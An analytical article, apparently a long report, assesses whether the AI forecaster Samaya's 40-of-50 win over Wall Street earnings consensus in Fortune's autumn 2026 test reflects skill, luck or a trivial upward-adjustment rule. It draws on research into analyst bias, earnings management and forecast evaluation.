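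Even a model trained on reported earnings would probably make more of the same mistakes as analysts if it also used their notes. Its forecasts could become more accurate but less valuable to a hedge fund that already has the consensus estimates.

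## Why do most companies beat the consensus?

If analysts' estimates were too high as often as too low, about half of all companies would beat the consensus. In the season that *Fortune* tested, 88% of S&P 500 companies had reported third-quarter results by November 6, 2026, and 84% of those had beaten the consensus on EPS, according to FactSet figures in MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). The five-year average share of companies beating on EPS is 78%, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026).

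Total earnings were only 2.7% above estimates, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%. In the first quarter of 2026, 84% of companies had also beaten on EPS, but total earnings were 18.2% above estimates, as FactSet's earnings analyst Butters reported in *Market Is Punishing Negative EPS Surprises More Than Average for Q1* (2026). So the share of companies that beat estimates is a poor guide to how far off the estimates were.

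One reason is that the share of companies that beat counts every company equally, while the total surprise depends mostly on the companies with the biggest profits. A company that earns a tenth of the index's profit and misses by 20% takes two percentage points off the total surprise but changes the share of beats by only 0.2 points. Prior (2026) reports in *S&P 500 Q3 Earnings On Track For +28.9% Growth* that Amazon, for example, missed on both earnings and revenue.

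S&P 500 earnings beat estimates by an average of 7.5% over five years, so the estimates were too low in total as well as in most individual cases. The high share of beats wouldn't prove this by itself. Suppose a company earns $1.05 a share in four quarters out of five and $0.80 in the fifth, when something goes wrong. An analyst who always forecasts the company's average, $1.00, will be too low 80% of the time, but the good and bad surprises will cancel out over time.

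Some companies may beat the consensus because of good news that nobody could have foreseen. Citigroup strategists quoted by MarketWatch said that energy companies contributed most to the third quarter's positive surprises, after war in Iran pushed up the price of oil. This may help explain why Permian Resources exceeded the consensus by 10% in Roberts's test. However, the quarter ended on September 30, and the oil price is public, so analysts had about a month to update their estimates. Good news also can't explain why companies beat the consensus in most quarters, year after year, since analysts should eventually learn to expect it.

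### Profit and revenue

Companies beat the consensus less often on revenue than on earnings. By October 23, the Friday before the test began, only about a quarter of the index had reported. Of those companies, 83% beat the EPS consensus and 66% beat the revenue consensus, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). By November 13, 454 companies had reported, and the figures were 82.4% for EPS and 75.1% for revenue, according to Prior.

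Prior doesn't name the data firm, so a difference in method may explain some of the rise in the share of companies that beat on revenue. If the two counts are comparable, about 78% of the companies that reported after October 23 beat on revenue. All 50 companies in Roberts's test reported after that date.

The gap between profit and revenue beats also varies between earnings seasons. It was only three points in a partial count for the first quarter of 2026, reported in *84% of S&P 500 companies have beaten earnings estimates this quarter* (Estrada, 2026).

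| Quarter | Share of index reported | Beat on EPS | Beat on revenue | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 98% | 82% | 62% | 20 | FactSet |
| Q1 2025 | over 99% | 78% | 64% | 14 | FactSet |
| Q3 2025 | 99% | 83% | 76% | 7 | FactSet |
| Q1 2026 | 63% | 84% | 81% | 3 | Estrada |
| Q2 2026 | 99% | 87% | 77% | 10 | FactSet |
| Q3 2026, to October 23 | 24% | 83% | 66% | 17 | EconoTimes |
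| Q3 2026, to November 13 | 91% | 82% | 75% | 7 | Prior |

The EPS share is higher than the revenue share in every quarter and varies much less, ranging from 78% to 87% while the revenue share ranges from 62% to 81%. A good explanation for the beats should account for this difference too.

### Talking the estimates down

Companies have a strong motive to avoid missing earnings estimates. Over the past five years, shares in S&P 500 companies that missed fell an average of 3.1% from two days before the release to two days after, though only 1.1% this season, according to MarketWatch. The easiest way to avoid a miss is to persuade analysts to lower their estimates.

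Executives worked out decades ago that low expectations are easier to beat. In his follow-up article, Roberts retells a story from a 1997 *Fortune* article, "Learn to play the Earnings Game (and Wall Street will love you)". About two years before it was published, Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, and its sales chief, Steve Ballmer, gave analysts a typically grim account of the company's prospects at a meeting. Afterwards, the Goldman Sachs analyst Rick Sherlund congratulated them, saying "You guys scared the hell out of people", and the two executives gave each other a high five.

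The same story covered the top seven companies on *Fortune*'s most admired list, including Microsoft, Coca-Cola, Merck and Intel. Each had missed the consensus in fewer than five of the previous 20 quarters. But these were also some of the most successful companies of the decade, so they would probably have missed it less often than most even without the gloomy briefings.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki presented better evidence in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004). They followed analysts' estimates from early in the forecasting period until companies released their results. Estimates tended to start too high and come down until the company could beat them, a pattern the researchers call the walk-down.

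Richardson and colleagues also found that the walk-down to a beatable number was most pronounced where the company was about to issue new shares or its managers were about to sell their own. The company and its managers would then gain from a high share price just after the results. Estimates could also fall because analysts start out too optimistic and lower their forecasts as they learn more. But that would bring estimates down to about the right level, not below it, and it shouldn't depend on whether managers plan to sell their shares.

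In *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings Surprises* (2002), Matsumoto couldn't observe conversations between companies and analysts, so she used a model of companies' past earnings changes to estimate what analysts would normally have forecast. If the actual forecast was lower, she treated this as a sign that the company had guided analysts down. Companies were more likely to meet or exceed expectations if short-term investors owned more of their shares, and if they depended heavily on the confidence of customers, workers and suppliers. Her results suggest that these companies met or beat expectations partly by guiding forecasts down. But a forecast can also be unusually low for reasons her model leaves out, such as bad news about a competitor.

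The first quarter of 2025 looks like a typical walk-down. According to FactSet, 68 S&P 500 companies issued EPS guidance below analysts' estimates before the season, and 39 issued guidance above them. Analysts also cut their estimates in all 11 sectors, FactSet found. When the results came in, 78% of companies beat the consensus.

The quarter that Roberts tested looks quite different. FactSet reported that by early September 2026, only 41 companies had issued negative guidance for the third quarter, while 70 had issued positive guidance. Later in the autumn, FactSet found that analysts were raising their quarterly estimates for a third straight quarter, which implies that they had raised their third-quarter estimates too. Yet more companies beat the consensus in the third quarter than in early 2025.

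This counts against the simplest version of the account, in which companies beat estimates because they have just talked them down. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which companies keep estimates below what they expect to earn, even while raising guidance. If a company expects to earn $1.10 and analysts expect $1.00, it can raise its guidance to $1.05. Analysts then raise their estimates to match, FactSet counts the guidance as positive, and the company still beats by five cents. But because both rising and falling estimates fit the account, the direction of revisions can't be used to test it. Evidence about who gains from a low estimate, like that of Richardson and colleagues, is more useful.

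Formal guidance for a single quarter is also fairly rare. The 111 companies in FactSet's count are less than a quarter of the index. Others give guidance for the full year, or influence analysts less formally. Roberts writes that companies now use their investor relations staff to nudge analysts toward low targets. Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure has barred companies from giving important information to selected analysts before the public. This should limit what these conversations can achieve, but executives can still sound pessimistic on public calls.

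### Managing the earnings

A company can also raise the figure it reports. Profit depends on many judgments, such as how much to set aside for customers who may not pay. A company can also delay an advertising campaign by a few weeks or sell an asset before the quarter ends. Most of these choices are legal within limits, and a small change is often enough to beat the consensus. S&P Global has 291.6 million shares, so one extra cent of EPS requires about $2.9 million of profit, or 0.2% of what it earned from continuing operations in the quarter.

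Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser looked for evidence of this in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (1999). They counted how many companies missed analysts' forecasts by two cents, missed by one cent, matched them, beat them by one cent and so on. If companies didn't manage their earnings, these counts should rise and fall smoothly, because nothing about running a business makes a one-cent miss much rarer than an exact match. Instead, they found too few companies just below the forecast and too many at or just above it.

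This jump alone doesn't show whether companies lowered the estimates or raised their earnings. A company that talks analysts down from $1.02 to $1.00 and then reports $1.00 matches the consensus exactly, as does one that raises its reported earnings from $0.98 to meet a $1.00 estimate. But Degeorge and colleagues found similar jumps at two thresholds that companies can't move by talking to analysts. Companies were unusually likely to report a tiny profit rather than a tiny loss, and to match or slightly exceed their earnings of a year before. These jumps suggest that companies adjusted the earnings they reported.

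The companies that had apparently pushed their earnings just over a threshold also seemed to perform worse afterwards than similar companies, as one would expect if they had counted profit from later quarters early. Matsumoto's study found similar evidence. Among companies that met expectations, those with the strongest motives to do so were more likely to have unusually high accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs before or after the cash changes hands.

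Earnings management can explain small beats much better than large ones. A company can add a cent or two to EPS by delaying some advertising, but it could hardly produce the 18.2% surprise of early 2026 that way. Earnings management also explains part of the gap between EPS and revenue. Reported revenue leaves less room for judgment than profit, and a company can't raise it by cutting costs or buying back shares. A company can book a sale early, but it then has one fewer sale to count in the next quarter.

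Adjusted EPS gives companies another way to beat the consensus, because they decide which costs to exclude as exceptional, though data firms limit this freedom when they restate results.

### What analysts stand to gain

Many analysts have reasons not to object when a company steers them toward an estimate that is too low, even though investors pay for accurate forecasts. Their employers may want to sell the company's shares or advise it on a merger, and analysts themselves value time with its executives.

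In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik linked analysts' forecasts to their later job moves and found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious broker. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus did better. When analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell, their job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

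Optimistic forecasts make a miss more likely, so Hong and Kubik's evidence seems to conflict with a low consensus. Timing helps to explain the conflict. Hong and Kubik used forecasts of annual earnings made months before the result. At that stage, a high forecast helps to sell shares and pleases management, but just before the release, management would prefer a low one.

*The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* (Ke and Yu, 2006) found that analysts whose forecasts started out too high and ended up too low were less likely to lose their jobs than others. Their forecasts were also more accurate, despite the deliberate bias. Ke and Yu think executives rewarded these analysts with better information, which improved their accuracy more than the bias reduced it.

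Their data come from before Regulation Fair Disclosure, when executives could legally share much more in private. Analysts probably gain less from pleasing management now, but the share of companies that beat the consensus remains high, so analysts' wish for access is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Do analysts herd?

Analysts herd when they move their forecasts closer to other people's than their own information justifies. The head of research at Zacks told Roberts that "there is safety in numbers". An analyst who is wrong alone may have to explain the mistake to clients, but has an excuse if 20 others were wrong too.

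Trueman showed in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994) how this could arise even if every analyst is rational. In his model, some analysts have better information than others, but clients can't tell which, so they judge ability partly from the forecasts. Good analysts often have similar information, so a forecast close to those already published looks more like the work of a good analyst. A weaker analyst therefore gains by moving his forecast toward the others, even when his own information suggests something else. The model also predicts that analysts will stay too close to what people expected before any of them published. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real analysts do this.

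Herding is hard to measure because analysts can publish similar forecasts for good reasons. They read the same guidance and listen to the same calls. If a company says it will earn about $1.00 and 20 analysts forecast between $0.99 and $1.01, they may all believe the company.

In *Who herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati got around this by comparing each forecast with the consensus when the analyst published it and the earnings the company later reported. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst's best estimate is $1.10. If she herds, she might publish $1.05. Earnings will then beat her forecast more than half the time, because it is below her best estimate. If she exaggerates her disagreement and publishes $1.15, earnings will fall short of her forecast more than half the time.

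So they took all the forecasts above the consensus and calculated how often they were higher than reported earnings. They then took the forecasts below the consensus, calculated how often those were lower than reported earnings, and averaged the two shares. An average of 50% means that analysts neither herd nor exaggerate. Some invented figures show how it works:

| Analysts' behavior | High forecasts that were above earnings | Low forecasts that were below earnings | Average |
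|---|---|---|---|
| Publish their best estimate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Herd | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Exaggerate their disagreement | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Don't herd, but are all too pessimistic | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The last row shows why they averaged the two shares. If companies have persuaded all the analysts to lower their forecasts, fewer of the high forecasts will be too high and more of the low ones will be too low. Averaging roughly cancels these changes, so general pessimism doesn't look like herding. The same is true of an event that raises earnings across a whole industry.

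Bernhardt and colleagues found an average above 50%, meaning that analysts tended to go too far from the consensus in the direction their own information pointed. An analyst may do this because she trusts her own research too much, or to get noticed, since clients have little reason to pay for a forecast that matches the average.

The Zacks executive could still be right about what analysts do. An overconfident analyst might expect a company to earn $1.20 a share when her evidence supports only $1.10. If she then publishes $1.15 out of caution, she has moved toward the consensus, but her forecast is still too high. The test compares her published forecast with the company's actual earnings, not with her private estimate.

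A consensus can also look like the result of herding when no analyst is herding. Suppose guidance points to $1.00, while ten analysts' own research points to $1.10 on average. If each analyst considers the guidance as reliable as her own research, she will reasonably give them equal weight, and the average forecast will be $1.05. But the ten pieces of research together are much more reliable than any one of them. If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate gives the guidance a weight of only one eleventh and comes to about $1.09. Averaging the forecasts counts the guidance ten times, once in each forecast, so deliberately low guidance keeps the consensus low.

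Roberts attributes Samaya's success to freedom from peer pressure and freedom from executives' influence, and the research supports the second reason better. If analysts exaggerate their differences rather than hide them, a forecaster gains little from being immune to peer pressure. Herding also keeps forecasts near whatever number people started from, so it makes them too low only if that number was already too low.

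### Which way the consensus errs

In the last days before a release, guidance, earnings management and analysts' wish to please executives all make the reported figure more likely to be above the consensus. An outsider can therefore predict the likely direction of the consensus error without studying the company. On recent figures, the consensus for a large US company's EPS is about four times as likely to be too low as too high. For revenue, the ratio is closer to two or three to one and varies more.

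Roberts names very few cases, but they fit this pattern. All three companies for which he gives EPS figures beat the consensus on EPS, but only one of the four whose revenue he describes beat it on revenue.

The size of the error is much harder to predict. Total earnings exceeded estimates by 18.2% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.7% in the third. For the fourth quarter of 2022, with most companies reported, Butters found a figure of 1.3% in *S&P 500 Companies Are Reporting Smaller EPS Surprises for 7th Straight Quarter* (2023). Statistical models can correct for some of this bias, and even a forecaster with no knowledge of a company could be more accurate than the consensus fairly often by guessing slightly above it. But a correction based on the surprises of early 2026 would have been far too large by the autumn.

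## Could luck or a simple rule explain 40 wins out of 50?

If Samaya were only as accurate as the consensus, each of the 50 cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of 40 or more heads in 50 tosses is about 0.000012, or one in 84,000. Roberts didn't publish a significance test, so this probability and the ones that follow are new calculations based on his score and public data about earnings seasons.

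For 40 wins in 50, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true win rates that fit a score, is about 67% to 89%. If the cases were independent, Samaya would probably win at least two-thirds of the time over many similar companies.

A coin flip slightly overstates the chances of a forecaster who knows nothing. Someone who moves away from the consensus at random picks the right direction half the time, but sometimes still loses by going too far. Pure luck is therefore a poor explanation for the score, unless the 50 cases amounted to far fewer independent ones.

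### Shared shocks

Unlike coin tosses, companies' results often depend on the same events. By early September 2026, the price of oil had risen 31% since the end of June, according to FactSet, and analysts had raised their forecast of the energy sector's third-quarter profits by 13%. A forecaster who thought they hadn't raised it enough could have won or lost on several energy companies, depending on whether that one judgment was right.

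Other forecasters face the same problem. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) develops ways to compare two forecasters across many countries and applies them to forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund. The gaps between the two organizations' errors were strongly correlated across countries, because common shocks such as the global financial crisis hit many of them at once.

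Suppose each pair of Samaya's results has the same correlation, ρ, where 0 means that a win on one company doesn't help predict the result on another, and 1 means that Samaya wins or loses on all of them together. Then n results carry as much information about the win rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. Because each company's result is correlated with 49 others, even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 50 results to the equivalent of 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 14.5, independent ones.

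| Correlation between cases | Equivalent independent cases | Same win rate | Chance with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.000012 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 20 of 25 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | about 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.018 |
| 0.20 | about 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.19 |

At 0.05, coin flips would still be unlikely to produce this result, but the 95% interval for the win rate would widen to 55–93%. At 0.20, the score would be weak evidence for any conclusion.

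Past earnings seasons roughly indicate which row is realistic. In seven seasons between 2023 and 2026, the share of S&P 500 companies that beat EPS estimates ranged from 73% to 87%. If companies' results were unrelated, that share would usually stay within about 3.5 points of its average. The extra variation implies a correlation of about 0.01 between companies' beats, and the same calculation for revenue gives about 0.02. Seven seasons are too few for a precise figure, but 0.05 looks cautious and 0.20 looks far too high.

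Samaya's wins could also be less correlated than the companies' results. If good news lifts every company's profit, a forecaster who is above the consensus for every company wins every time. For a forecaster who is above it for half the companies and below it for the other half, the news helps with the first half and hurts with the second, so its effect on the number of wins mostly cancels out. Samaya was above the consensus in three of the five published cases and below it in two. If the other 45 were similarly mixed, news that moved all profits in the same direction can't have produced 40 wins by itself.

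### A rule that knows nothing about companies

Besides skill and luck, a simple rule is another possible explanation. Since most companies beat the consensus, a forecaster could raise the analysts' estimate for every company by a small fixed percentage, without using filings, news or AI.

Call the consensus C and the increase u, so that the rule forecasts C(1 + u). The consensus is positive for any company that analysts expect to make a profit. The rule wins when the reported figure is closer to C(1 + u) than to C, which means it must lie above the point halfway between them:

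reported figure > C(1 + u/2)

With a 1% increase, the rule wins whenever the company beats by more than 0.5%. For UPS, with a consensus of $1.62, the halfway point is just over $1.628, so a beat of a single cent is enough. The rule loses if the company misses, matches the consensus or beats it by less than 0.5%. (If analysts expect a loss, multiplying by 1.01 would make the forecast worse for the company, so the rule has to add 1% of the size of the loss instead.)

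As u gets smaller, the rule wins in nearly every case where the company beats the Wall Street estimate. An increase of a hundredth of a percent would therefore score about as well as possible. A count of wins would give full credit to a forecast of $1.62016 for UPS, even though that forecast is useless.

So the rule's score depends almost entirely on how many companies beat:

| Share of companies that beat | Example | Expected wins in 50 | Chance of 40 or more |
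|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | EPS, Q3 2026 | 42 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Revenue, Q3 2026 | 37.5 | 0.26 |
| 73% | EPS and revenue, Q4 2025 | 36.5 | 0.17 |
| 68% | Revenue, ten-year average | 34 | 0.04 |
| 62% | Revenue, Q3 2024 | 31 | 0.005 |

MarketWatch reported the EPS share for the third quarter of 2026, citing FactSet, and Prior reported the revenue share. FactSet counted 73% for both measures in the last quarter of 2025. The ten-year average for revenue is from EconoTimes. Zacks counted 61.8% for revenue in the third quarter of 2024.

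*Fortune*'s test mixed EPS and revenue estimates. If it had used 25 of each, raising every Wall Street estimate slightly would have been expected to win about 21 of the EPS cases and 19 of the revenue cases, for a total of about 40, the same as Samaya's score.

This estimate assumes that the 50 companies beat Wall Street's forecasts as often as the S&P 500 as a whole. *Fortune* and Samaya didn't pick them at random, so the companies' rate could easily have been ten points higher or lower. If it was 70%, the rule would have won 35 times and Samaya's 40 wins would look better, but if it was 90%, the rule would have won 45 times and beaten Samaya.

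### The rule on the published cases

The table below uses the five cases with full figures for a direct comparison and adds a second rule, which tries to correct the consensus by a realistic amount. This rule raises EPS estimates by 7.5% and revenue estimates by 1.8%, the five-year average surprises for the whole index. EconoTimes published those averages two days before the test began, so anyone could have used the rule in time. All errors are percentages of the reported figure.

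| Company and figure | Consensus | Samaya | Consensus + 1% | Consensus + five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | 1.3% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| UPS, adjusted EPS | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Palantir, revenue | 5.6% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Permian Resources, EPS | 9.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| Yum Brands, EPS | 4.5% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Mean error | 4.8% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
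| Wins against the consensus | | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The 1% rule wins four of the five, as Samaya did. The rule loses on Verizon, which missed on revenue, while Samaya lost on Yum Brands. Amazon and Google also missed on revenue, so the rule would have lost on both, as Samaya did. Including those two, each has four wins out of seven.

The two rules differ much more in accuracy. The 1% rule barely improves on the consensus, because it can reduce the error by at most 1% of the estimate. The second rule has a smaller average error but fewer wins, because its 7.5% increase overshot at UPS. (It would have won there too if measured against the $1.69 that UPS itself announced, instead of Roberts's $1.67.) A forecaster judged by wins would therefore do better with the 1% rule, even though the second rule is more accurate.

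Samaya's mean error of 2.2% is lower than that of either rule. Even the best fixed percentage increase for these five companies, 4.7%, chosen with hindsight, gives a mean error of 2.8%. Samaya was also closer than each rule in four of the five cases. But Roberts's selection probably favors Samaya, so its advantage over the rules may well be smaller across all 50.

### Signs of skill

If Roberts is right that Samaya won most of its cases by a considerable margin, it was doing something other than adding 1% to every estimate. A larger fixed increase could produce wide margins, but it would win less often. Adding 5%, for example, wins only when the company beats the estimate by more than 2.5%. Reported revenue was only 1.2% above estimates in total when the test began, so that rule would probably have lost most of the revenue cases. But Roberts doesn't say what he counts as considerable, so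 it's unclear whether three cents on UPS qualifies.

Samaya's below-consensus forecasts are probably better evidence. Suppose that 80% of the companies beat the consensus. A forecaster who always goes slightly above it is right 80% of the time and wins 40 of the 50 cases. A forecaster who goes below it for one company in five, chosen at random, gets the direction right in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and wins at most 34 on average. The chance of reaching 40 is about 4%. If the forecaster goes below for two companies in five, the average falls to 28 wins and the chance of reaching 40 is about 0.03%.

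Companies usually beat the consensus, so a forecaster who guesses below it will usually lose unless it has some idea which companies will miss. Samaya forecast below the consensus for Verizon and was right, but did the same for Yum Brands and was wrong. If it went below for 10 or 20 of the 50 companies and still won 40, the tendency of companies to beat the consensus can't account for its score. If Verizon and Yum were nearly the only ones, Samaya may have done little more than follow the rule. Someone with the spreadsheet could quickly count the forecasts below the consensus, and that number would be more informative than the number of wins.

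Some skill seems likely on balance, because no fixed adjustment could have come as close as Samaya did to both Verizon's revenue and Palantir's.

### How the choice of companies and figures could matter

Because Samaya helped choose the companies, its score may overstate how well it would do on companies in general. If it wins 80% of the time in industries it understands well and 60% elsewhere, a list that favored the first group could produce 40 genuine wins, but an investor who used Samaya across the whole market would see a lower win rate.

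The choice between EPS and revenue could matter as much. According to Zacks, 73.7% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported for the third quarter of 2024 beat estimates on EPS, 61.8% beat on revenue and 51.1% beat on both. About 33% therefore beat on one but not the other, and for those companies a slightly optimistic forecaster would win or lose depending on which figure was used.

PayPal is an example from *Fortune*'s list. It earned $1.45 a share against an estimate of $1.31, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *PayPal Q3 2026* (2026) reported, largely because it had bought back shares and so divided its profit among fewer of them. But its revenue of $8.58 billion was below the estimate of $8.71 billion, so the upward-adjustment rule would win on EPS but lose on revenue. Samaya lost, and Roberts doesn't say which figure the test used. If it was EPS, and Bloomberg's consensus was also $1.31, the analysts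 were 14 cents too low and Samaya was at least as far off, which means it forecast $1.31 or less, or $1.59 or more. If it was revenue, the loss would be easier to excuse, because the analysts were within about 1.5%.

Using both figures for every company would have avoided the issue and doubled the number of forecasts, but each company's two figures are closely related.

### Old estimates in the consensus

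A forecaster can also win because the consensus is out of date. According to FactSet, analysts' average estimate of Marathon Petroleum's third-quarter EPS rose from $10.43 to $19.79 between June 30 and September 4 as oil became more expensive. Suppose nine out of ten analysts forecast $19.79 and the tenth has not updated an estimate of $10.43. If the nine are right, the mean of $18.85 is almost 5% too low.

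In *Fortune*'s test, old estimates would be most likely to matter at energy companies, including Permian Resources, the subject of Samaya's most accurate published forecast. Samaya may have been right about Permian for better reasons. But if its only advantage was discarding old estimates, a hedge fund that already does this would learn nothing from its forecasts.

### A volunteer and a single season

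Samaya may have volunteered for the test after a lucky run in private trials, but that luck wouldn't have helped it forecast results that companies hadn't yet published.

Unreported failed tests are a bigger concern. Startups have little reason to publicize a poor result, such as 24 wins out of 50. If several made similar offers to journalists and only the successful ones became articles, readers would see impressive scores even from forecasters with no skill. If the cases were independent, this would hardly matter, because it would take about 84,000 startups guessing at random to produce one score like Samaya's. With a correlation of 0.05 between cases, it would take only 57. There probably weren't 57 such tests in autumn 2026, but there may have been a few.

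Forecasters can partly address this problem by publishing their forecasts in advance. Wall Street Arena's *Forecast Audit Log* (2026) lists earnings forecasts by AI models, each with a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast's text. Changing a single digit would change the code, and a public history shows when each entry appeared. On January 8, 2026, the log had 56 forecasts for 14 stocks. In one of them, a Claude model forecast Apple's EPS at $2.58, below a consensus of $2.65, and its revenue at $136.5 billion. Readers can check the bad forecasts as well as the good ones, and because that entry covers both EPS and revenue, nobody could later count only the figure that turned out better.

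A bigger sample from the same season would have helped only a little. If the correlation between cases (ρ) is 0.05, 500 companies provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, compared with 14.5 for 50 companies. That number can't exceed 1/ρ, or 20, however many companies report. Adding more quarters would help much more, because each brings different shocks.

The autumn of 2026 was also an unusual time to test a forecaster. Prior put S&P 500 earnings growth for the quarter at 28.9%. According to FactSet, analysts had raised their estimates by 1.2% in July and August, whereas over the previous five years they had cut them by an average of 1.7% in the first two months of a quarter. An optimistic forecaster does well when profits are growing quickly. In a sudden recession, more companies would miss their estimates, and both that forecaster and the upward-adjustment rule would win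 less often.

### What the spreadsheet could show

Anyone with all 50 forecasts, estimates and results could test the size of the errors instead of counting wins. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends significance tests alongside accuracy rankings, since a ranking can't show whether the best forecaster was merely lucky with the sample. One test it lists, the Diebold-Mariano test, takes the difference between two forecasters' errors in each case and checks whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. Users can measure the errors in whatever way matters to them, for instance by squaring them so that large mistakes count more. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) notes that the test also works when nobody knows how the forecasts were made, so it suits Samaya, whose method is unpublished.

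For the five published companies, Samaya's error averaged 2.5 percentage points less than the consensus's. The standard error, which measures how much that average would vary from sample to sample, is 2.3 points, mostly because of Yum Brands. The difference could therefore easily be chance, and more data are needed. With 50 companies and a similar spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points if the cases were independent. It would be larger if they were correlated, but a single quarter gives little information about how much larger.

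A fairer test would also replace the raw consensus with one corrected for its usual bias, with the size of the correction fixed in advance from earlier quarters. EPS and revenue need separate corrections because companies beat the consensus by different amounts on each. They also need separate scores, though the spreadsheet could reveal only a large difference between them. If Samaya won 20 of 25 cases on each, both win rates would have a 95% interval of about 61% to 91%, even if the cases were uncorrelated.

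Finally, the spreadsheet could show whether Samaya knew anything about individual companies beyond the general tendency to beat. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes tests of "forecast encompassing", which ask whether one forecast already contains all the useful information in another. For Samaya, one could fit this equation to the 50 cases, with everything in percent of the consensus:

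company's surprise = a + b × (Samaya's forecast − consensus)

The constant a measures the usual upward surprise, which the simple rule relies on. The slope b measures how much of Samaya's disagreement with analysts was justified. If b is zero, Samaya's forecasts add nothing to analysts' estimates once those are corrected for their general bias. If b is one and a is zero, Samaya's forecasts need no adjustment.

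For the five published companies, b is about 0.5 and a is about 3.3%. This means roughly half of each disagreement was justified, and companies did about three points better than that. Five selected cases can't rule out that b is zero, but the full 50, which Roberts already has, would give a much firmer answer.

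## How have statistical models and crowds done against analysts?

Researchers began comparing analysts' earnings forecasts with those of statistical models in the late 1960s. Analysts were usually more accurate at short horizons. Models have since become more competitive, mostly by using newer data or by starting from the analysts' own estimates.

### Last year's profit as a forecast

In 1978, Brown and Rozeff compared forecasts for 50 companies from 1972 to 1975 and found that analysts were more accurate than time-series models, which predict a company's earnings from its own past earnings. The simplest of these models, the random walk, predicts that EPS will be the same as last time. Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2010) report in *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* that more elaborate models of annual earnings rarely did much better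 than the random walk.

The analysts' lead in these early studies was often small. A 1982 study by Fried and Givoly covered 424 companies, using forecasts made about eight months before the end of the financial year. Analysts were off by 16.4% on average and the random walk by 20.3%. In a 1980 study by Collins and Hopwood, with forecasts made a year ahead, analysts were off by 31.7% and the best model by 32.9%.

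By the late 1980s, researchers had two explanations for analysts' lead over time-series models. Analysts have more kinds of information, including news about the industry, a company's sales and the economy. Their information is also more recent, because they can revise an estimate until the next earnings report, while a time-series model uses only data up to the last one.

Most early samples consisted of large, stable companies, partly because some models needed ten or twenty years of past earnings. Bradshaw and colleagues used a random walk, which needs only one earlier result, so they could include small and young companies too. Their data include about 845,000 monthly consensus forecasts of the current year's EPS for nearly 11,000 companies from 1983 to 2008. They subtracted the analysts' error from the random walk's error and expressed the difference as a percentage of the share price.

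In the month of the release, analysts were ahead by 2.82% of the share price, or $1.41 on a $50 share. Eleven months earlier, they were ahead by only 0.35%, or about 18 cents. Further ahead, the random walk was sometimes better, particularly for companies new to the I/B/E/S database:

| Analysts' lead, as % of share price | 11 months before release | 23 months | 35 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 0.35 | −0.14 | −0.41 |
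| In the database for at least five years | 0.41 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| In their first year in the database | 0.18 | −0.56 | −1.16 |

The results also varied with company size and analyst coverage. For companies with below-median sales, the random walk's lead at 23 months was almost 1.5% of the share price. For companies with only one or two analysts, the analysts' lead at 11 months was just 0.12%.

At least three-quarters of the analysts' 2.82% lead just before the release came from public information. By then, analysts had seen the company's results for the first three quarters of the year, while the random walk still used the previous year's total. When Bradshaw and colleagues let the random walk use the latest four quarters instead, the analysts' lead was no more than 0.62% at any horizon.

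Analysts' advantage in accuracy was largest when they forecast a fall in EPS. Eleven months before the earnings release, it was 2.09% of the share price for forecast falls and less than 0.01% for forecast rises. Analysts forecast rises five times as often as falls.

The study covers only annual earnings. Bradshaw and colleagues thought a random walk was unlikely to beat analysts on a single quarter, where analysts' extra information helps them most. *Fortune*'s test covered a single quarter and took place after that quarter had ended.

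### Giving the model newer data

If analysts win because they have more and newer information, a model given such information should do better. Ball and Ghysels tested this in *Automated Earnings Forecasts* (2018), using mixed data sampling (MIDAS).

An ordinary quarterly model turns three months of oil prices or share returns into one number. A MIDAS regression gives each month its own weight, so a recent month can count for more than an earlier one. It can also use new data before the quarter is over, so a forecast of third-quarter EPS made at the end of July can include July's share return.

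*Forecasting in a Data-Rich Environment* (Zhou, 2014), a dissertation that Ghysels supervised, describes an early version in detail. It covers 1,474 US companies, each with at least 15 years of unbroken quarterly earnings, and uses 14 predictors. Seven are economic measures, such as industrial production, the oil price and interest rates. Two are the return and volatility of the company's shares, and five come from its accounts, such as inventory and profit margin.

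Fifteen years of quarterly earnings provide only 60 observations, too few to estimate the effects of 14 predictors at once. Zhou therefore ran a separate regression for each predictor and combined the 14 resulting forecasts for each company, giving each forecast a weight based on its past accuracy. She re-estimated the weights for each forecast date, using only earlier data. During the 2008 financial crisis, weight shifted from the accounting predictors to the economic ones.

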